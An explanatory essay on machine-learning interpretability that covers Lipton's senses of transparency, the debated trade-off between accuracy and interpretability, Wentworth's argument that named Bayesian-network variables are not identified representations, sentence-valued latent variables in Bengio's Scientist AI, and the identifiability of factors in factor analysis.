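# Interpretability, Identified Internal Representations, and the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Transparency in Machine Learning

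## What makes a model transparent, and where the idea of a trade-off came from

A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning inputs into a prediction. A computer works out its details from past examples. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some models fit on an index card, while others contain billions of numbers and nobody can follow them by reading. Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the study of how people can understand such models. Two of the field's long-running disputes are whether a person can understand a model without knowing what its internal parts stand for, and how much accuracy a builder gives up by requiring a model that people can understand.

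### Two models for one loan

Suppose a bank has records of several thousand past loans and knows three facts about each borrower: the number of late payments in the last two years (L), the debt ratio (D, monthly debt payments as a share of income) and the average age of the borrower's accounts in years (A). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists similar inputs for credit scores from the American company FICO. The bank uses a model to predict who will repay, and grants a loan when the model predicts repayment.

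One option is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks. Training might produce this one:

- three or more late payments: refuse
- fewer than three, and a debt ratio of 0.40 or less: grant
- fewer than three, a debt ratio above 0.40, and accounts at least two years old on average: grant
- fewer than three, a debt ratio above 0.40, and younger accounts: refuse

Another option is a neural network, which passes weighted sums of the inputs through intermediate quantities called hidden units. A very small one, with two hidden units, might look like this:

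h₁ = max(0, 0.9L + 2.0D − 0.3A + 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.4L + 3.0D + 0.2A − 1.0)

score = 1.2 − 0.8h₁ − 0.5h₂

The bank grants the loan if the score is above zero. For an applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 0.5 and four-year-old accounts, h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.9 and the score is 0.11, so the bank grants the loan, just as it would using the tree.

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. The network has eleven. The tree has three thresholds, plus the choice of which fact to check at each fork and which verdict to give at each end. A model's internal representations are quantities that it computes while handling a case and that carry information about something. In this network, they are h₁ and h₂. Large networks repeat the same kind of arithmetic through many layers. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on loans that the bank kept out of training.

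### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton noticed that researchers called models interpretable for different reasons, often without defining the term. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model has it if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. The tree passes easily, and so does the network, since its sums take only a minute or two with a pocket calculator. For simulatability, size matters more than the type of model, and Lipton remarks that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes an ambiguity about whether the whole model or only a single prediction must be easy to follow. A tree with ten levels of forks can have 1,024 endings, but each applicant passes through only ten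 checks, so a clerk could process applicants all day without seeing the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of model types that still uses Lipton's scheme, limits the depth of its standard trees to keep them simulatable.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan tree qualifies because every fork can be read as a plain sentence about a borrower. In the network, h₁ rises with late payments and debt and falls as accounts get older, so a loan officer might call it "financial strain". But h₂ rises with debt and account age and falls with late payments, and lenders have no obvious word for that, so the network is not decomposable. The tree would not be decomposable either if the bank replaced its column names with anonymous codes, although anyone could still carry out the checks. Even a named part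 can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when it predicts flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, training provably reaches a single solution. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes training one small network 100 times on the same simple data, with different random starting weights, and getting 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Trees do only somewhat better. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. In this sense, a linear model is more transparent than either of the bank's models.

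Later writers have not always kept these senses separate. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The two-unit network is a counterexample, since nobody can say what h₂ represents even though anyone can compute it. Conversely, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a person can interpret a model's components without understanding the whole model.

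### Built to be read, or explained afterwards

An intrinsically transparent model is designed so that people can follow its computation. For example, a bank that assesses applicants with a decision tree can explain a refusal by showing the applicant the path through the tree. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation people cannot follow by reading it. If the bank uses an opaque model, it needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is finished. The method might highlight the inputs that most affect the score, find similar past applicants, or fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one on cases close to the one being explained.

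As Lipton says, this approach is attractive because the bank can keep its most accurate model and explain it after the fact. The worry is that the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so the bank could use the explanation and drop the original. An imitation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Even where its outputs agree with the model's, it can still use different information to reach them. If late payments are more common in some districts, an imitation could predict most refusals from the applicant's postcode, even though the network never receives a postcode. That explanation would give the customer a false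 reason for the refusal.

The two approaches sometimes overlap. Researchers who try to work out what h₂ responds to are examining the model's own parts, but they do so after training, and nobody designed those parts to be understood.

### Identified and identifiable

An internal representation is *identified* when people know what it corresponds to in the world and have checked. Calling h₁ "financial strain" because of its weights is a guess. It becomes an identification when someone compares h₁ with independent evidence of strain across many borrowers and finds that the two correlate.

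In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the model's assumptions fix it uniquely. The hidden units of the loan network are not identifiable. If we double all four numbers in the formula for h₁ and halve its weight in the score from 0.8 to 0.4, every applicant still gets exactly the same score, so no amount of loan data could distinguish the two versions.

A model can have either property without the other. A weighted sum fitted to anonymous columns can have unique weights that mean nothing to anyone. A researcher might also establish what h₁ tracks in the network the bank uses, even if a second training run would have produced different units. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, treats the lack of a unique solution as a reason deep networks are less transparent. That seems right as a complaint about training, but it is much weaker when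 applied to a finished network, because its weights are fixed and can be studied.

### Where the trade-off came from

The best-known early statement that transparency reduces accuracy comes from Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who divided his profession into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed some simple formula for how nature had produced their data and then estimated its parameters. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a method by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the 2%, though he thought their approach gave up interpretability. In prediction, he wrote, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict".

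Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once explained a large tree about court delays to an assembly of Colorado judges. He chose not to comment on a split that set apart a slow district, but on his way out he overheard a judge tell a colleague, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 partly randomised trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

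Data supported the prediction grades. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets that Breiman tried, but the gap varied. The forest lowered the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. The comparison was also between two particular algorithms, and the single trees came from CART, a 1984 program that Breiman had helped to write. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman's "simple" models were apparently only linear models and unoptimised trees of this kind.

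Breiman thought people should first get an accurate model and then extract information from it. His example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability and was familiar to doctors, had an error rate of 17.4%, and its largest standardised weights were on variables 7 and 11. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much the forest's errors increased, and found that variables 12 and 17 mattered most. A forest using either of these alone had an error rate of 14.3%, while a logistic regression using only 7 and 11 had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. The more readable model had therefore led to the wrong variables. The scrambling test is now called a post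 hoc explanation, so Breiman's answer to the trade-off he described was to accept an opaque model and explain it afterwards.

By 2013 the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability had its own section in the first edition of a standard textbook by James, Witten and colleagues. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* by Luke Muehlhauser, then its head. Muehlhauser summarised what he called a common view, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it and inspecting its workings allows further checks, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent. He pointed to a 2003 chart by Schultz and Cronin that plotted a handful of methods by "robustness" and transparency, in which the more robust methods were generally less transparent.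 "Robust" meant flexible and useful across many problems, which differs from being accurate on one problem. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the sample was tiny but said, without giving figures, that the trend held more widely.

He presented the view to question it. He asked whether a logic-based system would still be easy to inspect with 100,000 rules instead of 200, and how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface through which people inspect it. In a footnote, he also doubted that a Bayesian network (a probabilistic model drawn as a graph) with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is any clearer than a large neural network.

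The picture that most people now associate with the trade-off came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. A chart in DARPA's slides for prospective contractors illustrated the same tension by plotting types of model on two axes, with the horizontal axis labelled "Explainability (notional)". David Gunning, who ran the programme, and David Aha also called the chart notional when they reprinted it in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Rudin complains that the chart used no data and that its axes have no units.

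So the chart illustrates a belief but isn't evidence for it. People also disagreed about where the methods belonged. DARPA's call lists probabilistic graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks, among the new and more opaque techniques, while Muehlhauser quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky describing Bayesian networks as much more transparent to inspection than complicated neural networks.

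### Two separate questions

To measure a trade-off, one has to say what the builder gives up and in exchange for what. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the builder's task as a formula. Among all models f in some class, find the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f).

The first term is the average error on the n training examples zᵢ. The penalty might count the forks in a tree, and C sets how much extra error the builder will accept to remove one fork. The constraint is a hard rule, such as "no more than three forks". Both kinds of restriction are transparency constraints. The accuracy loss is the performance that a builder gives up by imposing one, with the same data and computing power.

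This makes one of the two questions precise: how much accuracy is lost, and on what kinds of problem? The other question is whether people can understand a model only if its internal representations are identified. Answering one question does not answer the other. Breiman's logistic regression had named medical inputs and readable weights, but it predicted poorly. The two-unit loan network is simple enough to work through by hand, yet one of its units has no name. Rudin and colleagues give a starker example when they ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. A builder could therefore give up accuracy for simplicity and still not get a model whose parts mean anything to its users.

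There are several kinds of evidence on these questions. An argument can use a single example to show that two ideas are distinct, but it can't show how often or by how much they differ. A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, but its proof doesn't establish whether a hospital's records meet them.

Benchmarks measure the accuracy gap by running several algorithms on the same fixed data. The result applies only to those algorithms, and a better decision tree may exist than the one a given program found. Rudin and colleagues add that in practice people use a readable model to find faults in the data, fix them and train again, and a benchmark on fixed data misses any accuracy gained that way. Training experiments, which compare networks that differ only in a transparency constraint, come closest to measuring how much accuracy is lost to transparency itself, though only for that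 constraint, task and network size.

Researchers can inspect a trained network to confirm a guess about what a hidden unit represents, especially if they change the unit and the output shifts as they predicted. A failure to find anything they can name is harder to interpret, because the tools may be at fault. Molnar and colleagues also note that researchers have no ground-truth explanations to check their results against, whereas they can check predictions against known outcomes.

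Only experiments with people measure understanding directly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), for example, reports a survey that tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. The results of such experiments depend on the participants and their tasks. Cases from hospitals, courts and laboratories show consequences that test sets don't contain, such as whether someone caught a data-entry error. But they rarely compare a hospital or court that used a transparent model with a similar one that used an opaque model, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to transparency.

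## Do named variables make a probabilistic model interpretable?

Bayesian networks have a reputation for being readable, and textbook examples name every variable in plain English. This makes them a good test of whether people need to know what a model's parts stand for. In a 2013 footnote for MIRI, Muehlhauser doubted that large networks are readable when their nodes match no human concept.

Muehlhauser gave no argument for the footnote. Elsewhere in the article he mentioned that one advantage of Bayesian networks over large sets of logical rules is that people can query them for the probability of a claim. But a person can query a network about rain only if they know which node represents rain. Nine years later, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) made this problem the centre of a fuller argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

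### The sprinkler network without its names

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable, arrows to each variable from its parents, and a table of each variable's probabilities given its parents' values. Wentworth's example comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed these networks. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether a sprinkler is used. Either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

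Three of these variables are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that rain has probability 0.2, that the sprinkler runs with probability 0.3 whether or not it rains, and that the ground is wet if either occurs. There are four possible cases:

- rain and sprinkler: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- rain only: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- sprinkler only: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- neither: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The ground is wet in the first three cases, which have a total probability of 0.44. It rains in the first two, which total 0.2. Someone who finds the ground wet should therefore raise the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain falls back to 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, because the sprinkler accounts for the wet ground. If they learn that it didn't run, rain is certain. The network looks so easy to understand because a sensible person would reason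 in much the same way.

Now replace "rain" with q7, "sprinkler" with m2 and "wet" with z4.

| With names | With random strings | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain) | P(q7) | 0.20 |
| P(sprinkler) | P(m2) | 0.30 |
| P(wet) | P(z4) | 0.44 |
| P(rain given wet) | P(q7 given z4) | 0.45 |
| P(rain given wet and sprinkler) | P(q7 given z4 and m2) | 0.20 |
| P(rain given wet and no sprinkler) | P(q7 given z4 and not m2) | 1.00 |

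Renaming the variables changes none of the numbers, because the calculation doesn't depend on the names. The same program could even model something else. Wentworth suggests sleep quality, which depends on room temperature and exercise. If the room is too hot with probability 0.2, the sleeper skips exercise with probability 0.3, and either one causes a bad night's sleep, then the probability that the room was too hot, given a bad night's sleep, is about 0.45.

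Wentworth argues that writing "rain" on a node does nothing to make that node track rain, because the names play no part in the calculation. In his view, interpretability is about connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. For a neural network, a typical success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees. For a Bayesian network, the equivalent would be removing the names and working out what each node represents, and Wentworth claims that people are no better at doing this for nodes than for neurons. He even sees one advantage in neural networks, which is that their parts have no names for people to mistake for knowledge.

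The table is enough to show that a name alone doesn't make a node an identified representation, so naming the variables doesn't make a probabilistic model interpretable. The claim that such a model is as hard to interpret as a neural network has much less support, because Wentworth compares a single node with a single neuron and offers no pair of models that do the same job. Most of the replies concern this second claim. One commenter objected that a small causal diagram and a tree-recognising neural network were too different to compare.

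### Following a calculation without knowing its subject

Ash Gray, a commenter on the post, separated two things that people want from an interpretable model: to see how its components combine to produce an output, and to have some assurance that the components' names match things in the world. Wentworth's argument concerns only the second, which is known as symbol grounding. The first is close to Lipton's simulatability, and the sprinkler network still has it after losing its names. A reader can see that q7 and m2 are independent, that either is enough for z4, and that once z4 is known, learning of m2 makes q7 less likely. But the reader can't tell whether q7 represents rain.

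Sometimes an engineer needs only the first kind of understanding. Another commenter gave the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. An engineer who recognises one in an unfamiliar program can replace it with a tested library routine without knowing whether the signal comes from speech or an earthquake.

Alex Khripin argued that the point of interpretability is to understand how a model might go wrong. A handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, and anyone who reads its code can predict this. Khripin would call the detector interpretable but not robust. Wentworth replied that it isn't interpretable, at least as a tree detector, because people who interpret its output as "tree" will be wrong.

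Khripin and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. Khripin can predict the failure because he knows the variable measures greenness. Someone who had seen only the name "tree" could not predict it. The example supports Wentworth's view that checked meanings matter and names don't, although the useful meaning is what the code implements, not what its author intended.

Khripin also gave the example of a neural network he had trained to approximate a physical system that a linear model already described fairly well. With the linear model, or with various simple nonlinear ones, he could easily guarantee that the output would change smoothly and in one direction in regions where he had no data. Constraining a sufficiently complex network in the same way took considerable effort. This is one engineer's experience with one system, but the guarantee clearly comes from the form of the model and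 would hold whatever its parts represented.

A related reply is that explicit inference limits what a system can do. A program built on a Bayesian network gets its answers by a known procedure. It multiplies entries from the tables, adds up the cases that fit the evidence and divides, so it is computing a conditional probability whatever q7 means. The weights of a neural network could implement almost any procedure, and researchers have to discover which. The commenter who made this point argued that it would be great progress to find a neural network carrying out Bayesian inference over some huge unlabelled graph, even if nobody could read the graph. People who build a Bayesian network directly already know that their system works this way.

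Wentworth partly accepted this but noted that, leaving aside the inference procedure, both networks are circuits in which each part depends directly on a limited set of others.

The reply also weakens as the network grows. Listing every case takes four rows for two yes-or-no causes, but more than a billion for 30. Inference programs save work by exploiting the missing arrows in a graph, but exact inference is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large network. Builders of large systems therefore approximate, and some train a neural network to estimate the answers. That network is only trained to match the known procedure, so someone still has to test how closely it does, and on which questions.

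### When the names come with the data

Another commenter rejected the claim that a network keeps the same content when random strings replace its variable names. The commenter argued that variables have names because the data came with names, and that removing the names turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one.

For observed variables, this seems right. The name "rain" on a column of records shows where the numbers came from, perhaps a rain gauge in the garden, and anyone who doubts the column can check the gauge. Khripin made the same point about the sprinkler network. A program might get "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. The people who act on the result use this knowledge, but the arithmetic doesn't, so the program would work just as well if random strings replaced the names, though its users would lose their means of checking it.

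Even a well-documented name can be wrong. The sensor may report an open valve when the pipe is blocked. Wentworth extended his argument to ordinary software, where a variable's value often drifts from what the programmer thinks it holds, and he pointed out that many common bugs are of this kind. He agreed that the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems than in handwritten ones of the same size. A critic took this as a concession that deep learning is less interpretable. Wentworth answered that the comparison must be between models that solve the same problems. People can't handwrite a probabilistic model that does what deep learning does, so a machine would have to generate that model too.

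Named data can't establish what latent variables mean, because a program infers them and nobody observes them. Suppose the ground is sometimes wet on dry days when the sprinkler was off, and a fitting program adds a hidden cause, h, to explain this. An analyst might call h "dew", but it could also be a leaking pipe, a neighbour's hose or a mixture of these, and the fitted probabilities would be the same in each case. Often the data don't even determine h uniquely. To justify the name "dew", the analyst needs other evidence, such as whether h tends to be present on cold, clear mornings.

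A further comment suggested that generative models, which can produce imitation data, make such checks easier because the analyst can change one latent variable and see how the output changes. In a model that generates images, changing a node might alter only the leaves in a picture, which would suggest that the node doesn't represent the whole tree. This is a good test, but Wentworth pointed out that it also works on neural networks, some of which generate images too. He added that a single node is probably the wrong thing to change in any large system, since a high-level concept may involve many nodes together.

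### How much difference size makes

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth about the labels but thought his title went too far. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If it takes a quadrillion with deep learning and a trillion with a probabilistic program, the probabilistic program may still be easier in some sense, but people can understand neither. Byrnes suggested a title saying roughly that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

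How small M can be depends on the problem. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic programs to generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. The commenter thought they would need far fewer only where people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in experimental physics, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

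Neither condition holds for a model of the everyday world. In a later discussion, Byrnes considered facts like "tyres are usually black", which has exceptions for muddy tyres and tyres of other colours. He doubted that 175,000 parameters could hold all such facts, given that an average adult knows 20,000 words. That would leave fewer than nine parameters per word. And if a causal graph had 175 billion unlabelled arrows, a reader would learn nothing from seeing that one numbered node connects to another with a weight of 0.034.

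Accurate names would not fully solve this problem. In a reply to Khripin, Nathan Helm-Burger imagined a billion-node Bayesian network in which every node had an accurate description a few paragraphs long. He thought it would be easier to interpret than an equivalent neural network, but that people would still be overwhelmed and should not trust it with decisions about the fate of humanity. Using invented units, he guessed that if closing the gap in understanding took 1,000 units of progress, the labelled network would provide between one and five. At one minute per description, a person would need about 1,900 years to read them all nonstop. So even if people need identified representations to understand a model, they also need more than that.

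But some large models do seem understandable. The commenter xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, listed three: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread. They may be too complex for any one person to understand, but xuan considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models. xuan was replying to the writer Gwern's remark that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Byrnes agreed that Gwern's remark was an exaggeration, and proposed instead that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

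The simulators show that size alone doesn't make a model opaque. People wrote each part to do a particular job, so an engineer who works on shadows can leave the rest to colleagues. A learned model of the same size would not automatically be divided this way. As xuan acknowledged, the difficulty is getting a machine to build models as people do, and program synthesis, in which software writes programs to fit data, was still at an early stage at the time.

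Training the parts separately is one way to keep some of the advantage. For example, the builders of driving software might include a component that predicts lane boundaries, and train and test it against real ones. If they instead train the whole system to drive well, the numbers inside that component can come to represent anything that helps with driving. A commenter who made this distinction thought that separate training would let people build larger systems before control broke down, though the systems might perform much worse. Wentworth agreed that this was a real difference of degree. Separate training lets builders test each part against the concept it is named for, but a part that passes may still carry other information as well.

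### When a program learns the structure

Probabilistic programming lets people write a model as a program that includes random choices, while general-purpose software handles the inference. Stan is a widely used language for this. In a Stan forum discussion, *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a contributor wrote that Bayesian models can be completely opaque unless modelers write them to be understood, but that modelers can do this and readers generally expect it. The post also describes hybrids, including one in which a neural network replaced a numerically unstable estimate of galaxy mass. People could still read the overall model, but not that component.

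Writing a readable model takes someone who already knows roughly how the process works. Otherwise, software must learn the structure, and *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) explains why this is hard. At the start, nobody knows which variables interact or what functions connect them. The essay represents the problem as a factor graph, which breaks a joint probability distribution into factors that each involve only some of the variables. The sprinkler network factorises as

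P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet given rain and sprinkler).

Here each factor is a short table, but a factor can be any nonlinear function of its variables, so even a graph with few connections could contain functions that nobody can read. The number of possible graphs also grows very quickly with the number of variables. Three named variables allow 25 networks of arrows without loops, and ten allow about four quintillion. Those counts assume that people have already chosen the variables, the step Wentworth's argument is about.

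According to xuan, Bayesian programs learned by a machine can be readable even though their variable names are often uninformative. Structural interpretability, or whether a program's organisation makes sense, is separate from whether its variables have helpful names. In most applications that xuan knew of, the structure made sense because researchers had restricted the search to building blocks that people understand. For example, a system by Saad and colleagues (2019) models measurements over time by combining components such as linear trends, repeating cycles and sudden changes. An analyst can read off how likely a series is to contain a repeating cycle.

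The repeating component does better on Wentworth's test than the sprinkler names do. If we rename it q7, its formula still shows that it repeats, because its mathematical role is part of its definition. However, the formula doesn't show what causes the cycle. A twelve-month cycle in hospital admissions might come from the weather, the school year or the way a hospital keeps its records.

Researchers have also tried to supply the missing names automatically. For example, xuan cited work that uses natural language to guide program synthesis, and work that uses language models to make deliberately obscured code readable. A similar task arises with neural networks. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which engineers must reverse engineer to understand. Compiling a program usually discards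 the programmers' variable names. A language model can suggest plausible replacements, but each is another guess that someone must check.

Byrnes doubted that a model of the whole world would be interpretable in either sense. He accepted that researchers can build a readable model of handwritten characters, as Lake and colleagues did in 2015. But a world model might be a billion times more complicated, and he saw no way to attach English names to the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

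Readable structure may reduce performance on low-level visual patterns, xuan guessed, but not on tasks such as learning how the parts of furniture fit together. A more pessimistic comment under *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that gentle pressure towards sparse connections or symbolic programs barely changes a neural network, while strong pressure severely impairs it. The comment estimates that useful sparsity makes the use of computing power 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, but it cites no experiment and allows that some middle setting might work. Neither xuan nor the comment measured how much accuracy is lost.

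Some of the replies to Wentworth therefore hold up better than others when a machine learns the structure. Building blocks with fixed mathematical roles keep their meaning however large the model gets, and so do observed variables with documented sources. An explicit inference procedure still helps if people can check the approximations. The comparison with hand-built simulators is much weaker, and there is much less reason to expect a probabilistic model to have few enough parts to read, except in narrow or well-understood fields.

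### Variables written as sentences

A more recent proposal makes a variable's name part of the calculation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One component would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use the theories to give probabilities for answers. The latent variables would be statements in ordinary language that could each be true or false. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, has continued to develop this approach.

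In such a system, a variable might be the sentence "It rained here last night". A neural network would take the sentence as input, along with the evidence, and estimate the probability that it is true. If someone replaced the sentence with q7, the estimate would change, because the network computes it from the words. So the first step of Wentworth's argument no longer applies. But the estimate might still not be the probability of rain, because the network could respond to the words in a way that a reader wouldn't expect.

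One safeguard would be to require the probabilities to be consistent. The probabilities of "it rained" and "it did not rain" should add up to 1, and "it rained and the sprinkler ran" can't be more probable than "it rained". Two sentences with the same meaning should get the same probability. These rules would catch many errors, but a system could satisfy them all and still get the meanings of its variables wrong. If it swapped rain and sprinkler throughout, giving rain a probability of 0.3 and the sprinkler 0.2, the ground would still be wet with probability 0.44, so the system would fit records of wet and dry ground just as well. But the probability of rain given wet ground would be 0.68 instead of 0.45.

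A rain gauge would show whether the original or the swapped numbers are right. Out of 100 days with wet ground, it should record rain on about 45 if the original numbers are right and on about 68 if the swapped ones are. Some sentences must therefore be tied to measurements. The checks must also test whether the probability of rain rises and falls when it should, because a system that gave rain a probability of 0.2 every day would match the overall frequency while ignoring the evidence.

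A harder problem is that text records what people wrote, which may be false. A network trained on text could learn to estimate whether an informed person would assert a sentence, when its builders wanted the probability that the sentence is true. The two agree wherever informed people are right, so no test made up only of such cases could distinguish them. Researchers would need cases where experts were wrong and the truth came out later. In 1980, for instance, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but they later learned that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Researchers would also have to give the system the evidence that changed the experts' minds, since even an ideal reasoner might have agreed with the doctors without it.

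Builders would also need to know that the answer depends on the sentences. If the network can get from the evidence to the answer without using the sentences, they may be accurate and still not explain the result. Researchers could test this by changing the probability of one sentence and checking whether the answer changes as the sentence's meaning implies. For example, if they lower the probability of rain, the system should also lower the probability that an uncovered bucket contains water.

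These tests would turn some sentence variables into identified representations, but they wouldn't guarantee the rest. A system might treat statements that nobody can check differently from the ones in its tests, and those are the statements people most want help with. Builders could hide known answers during training, or ask about events that haven't happened yet, and see whether the probabilities are accurate. Good results would make it more likely that the variables for similar statements have their intended meaning, but extending that conclusion to very different statements would still require an assumption about how the network generalises.

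No theory is yet developed enough to prove such an assumption. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* tries to explain mathematically how a listener connects a speaker's words to variables in the listener's own probabilistic model of the world. The second of its two toy models covers nouns for rigid objects and the verbs that go with them, but the paper acknowledges that this model has big gaps. Until there is a better theory, evidence that a sentence variable means what it seems to mean has to come from comparing it with the world, as for any other node, though the sentence at least makes clear what to compare it with.

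## Mathematical limits on identifying hidden variables

Data may not uniquely determine a hidden variable, such as the possible "dew" in the sprinkler network. Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities and uses algebra simple enough to do by hand.

### Rotating the factors

The model is

x = Λz + ε

where x lists one person's scores on several tests, measured from the average, and z lists the person's hidden factors. Each number in the table Λ, called a loading, is the amount by which a score rises when a factor rises by one unit. The last term, ε, covers whatever affects only one test. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the model predicts that the scores have covariance ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the variances of ε. When scores are normally distributed, their averages and covariances are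 all that anyone can learn from them, however many people take the tests.

Now replace Λ with ΛR and z with Rᵀz, where R is a rotation. Because RRᵀ is the identity matrix, (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, and the predicted covariance stays the same. For example, suppose that two tests measure verbal skills and two measure numerical skills. A 45-degree rotation changes the loadings like this:

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General ability | Contrast |
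|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

In the original version, vocabulary and reading have covariance 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After the rotation, each factor contributes 0.32, for the same total. Vocabulary and arithmetic have zero covariance in both versions, because the two factors' contributions cancel after the rotation. One psychologist could report that people have separate verbal and numerical abilities, and another that they have a general ability and a leaning towards words or numbers. No set of scores on these tests would favour either account. The names can also mislead, since "general ability" suggests that good readers tend to be good at arithmetic, but the two are uncorrelated in these data.

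If the factors may be correlated, the choice is even wider. Taeb and Chandrasekaran (2018), in *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization*, note that any invertible matrix can then replace the rotation. The set of score patterns that the factors can produce together stays the same whichever matrix is used. Taeb and Chandrasekaran therefore suggest taking extra measurements, such as how many hours a week each person reads, and calculating how much of the shared variation these explain. This gives a meaning to part of that set without requiring the analyst to choose a rotation first.

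Even after one is chosen, naming a factor from its loadings is risky. Chang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Encoding for More-Interpretable Feature-Selecting Representations in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, point out, for a related model of count data, that loadings describe how factors produce the data, not how a program estimates a factor from the data. Suppose a fifth test, word problems, depends on both abilities. A high score on it is weaker evidence of verbal ability if the person is also good at arithmetic, just as wet ground is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler ran. The estimate of verbal ability therefore depends on the arithmetic score, even though arithmetic has a verbal loading of zero.

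### The disentanglement theorem

A plot of two independent normal variables with equal variance is round, so it looks the same after any rotation and can't show which axes are the original ones. If each ability were instead spread evenly between two limits, a plot of people's abilities would fill a square, and axes turned by 45 degrees would not line up with its sides. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that an analyst can recover independent factors from a linear model, apart from their order and scale, if at most one of them is normal.

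Neural networks also allow curved relationships, which brings the problem back. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied programs designed to recover the factors behind unlabelled images, such as an object's size and colour. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its variables.

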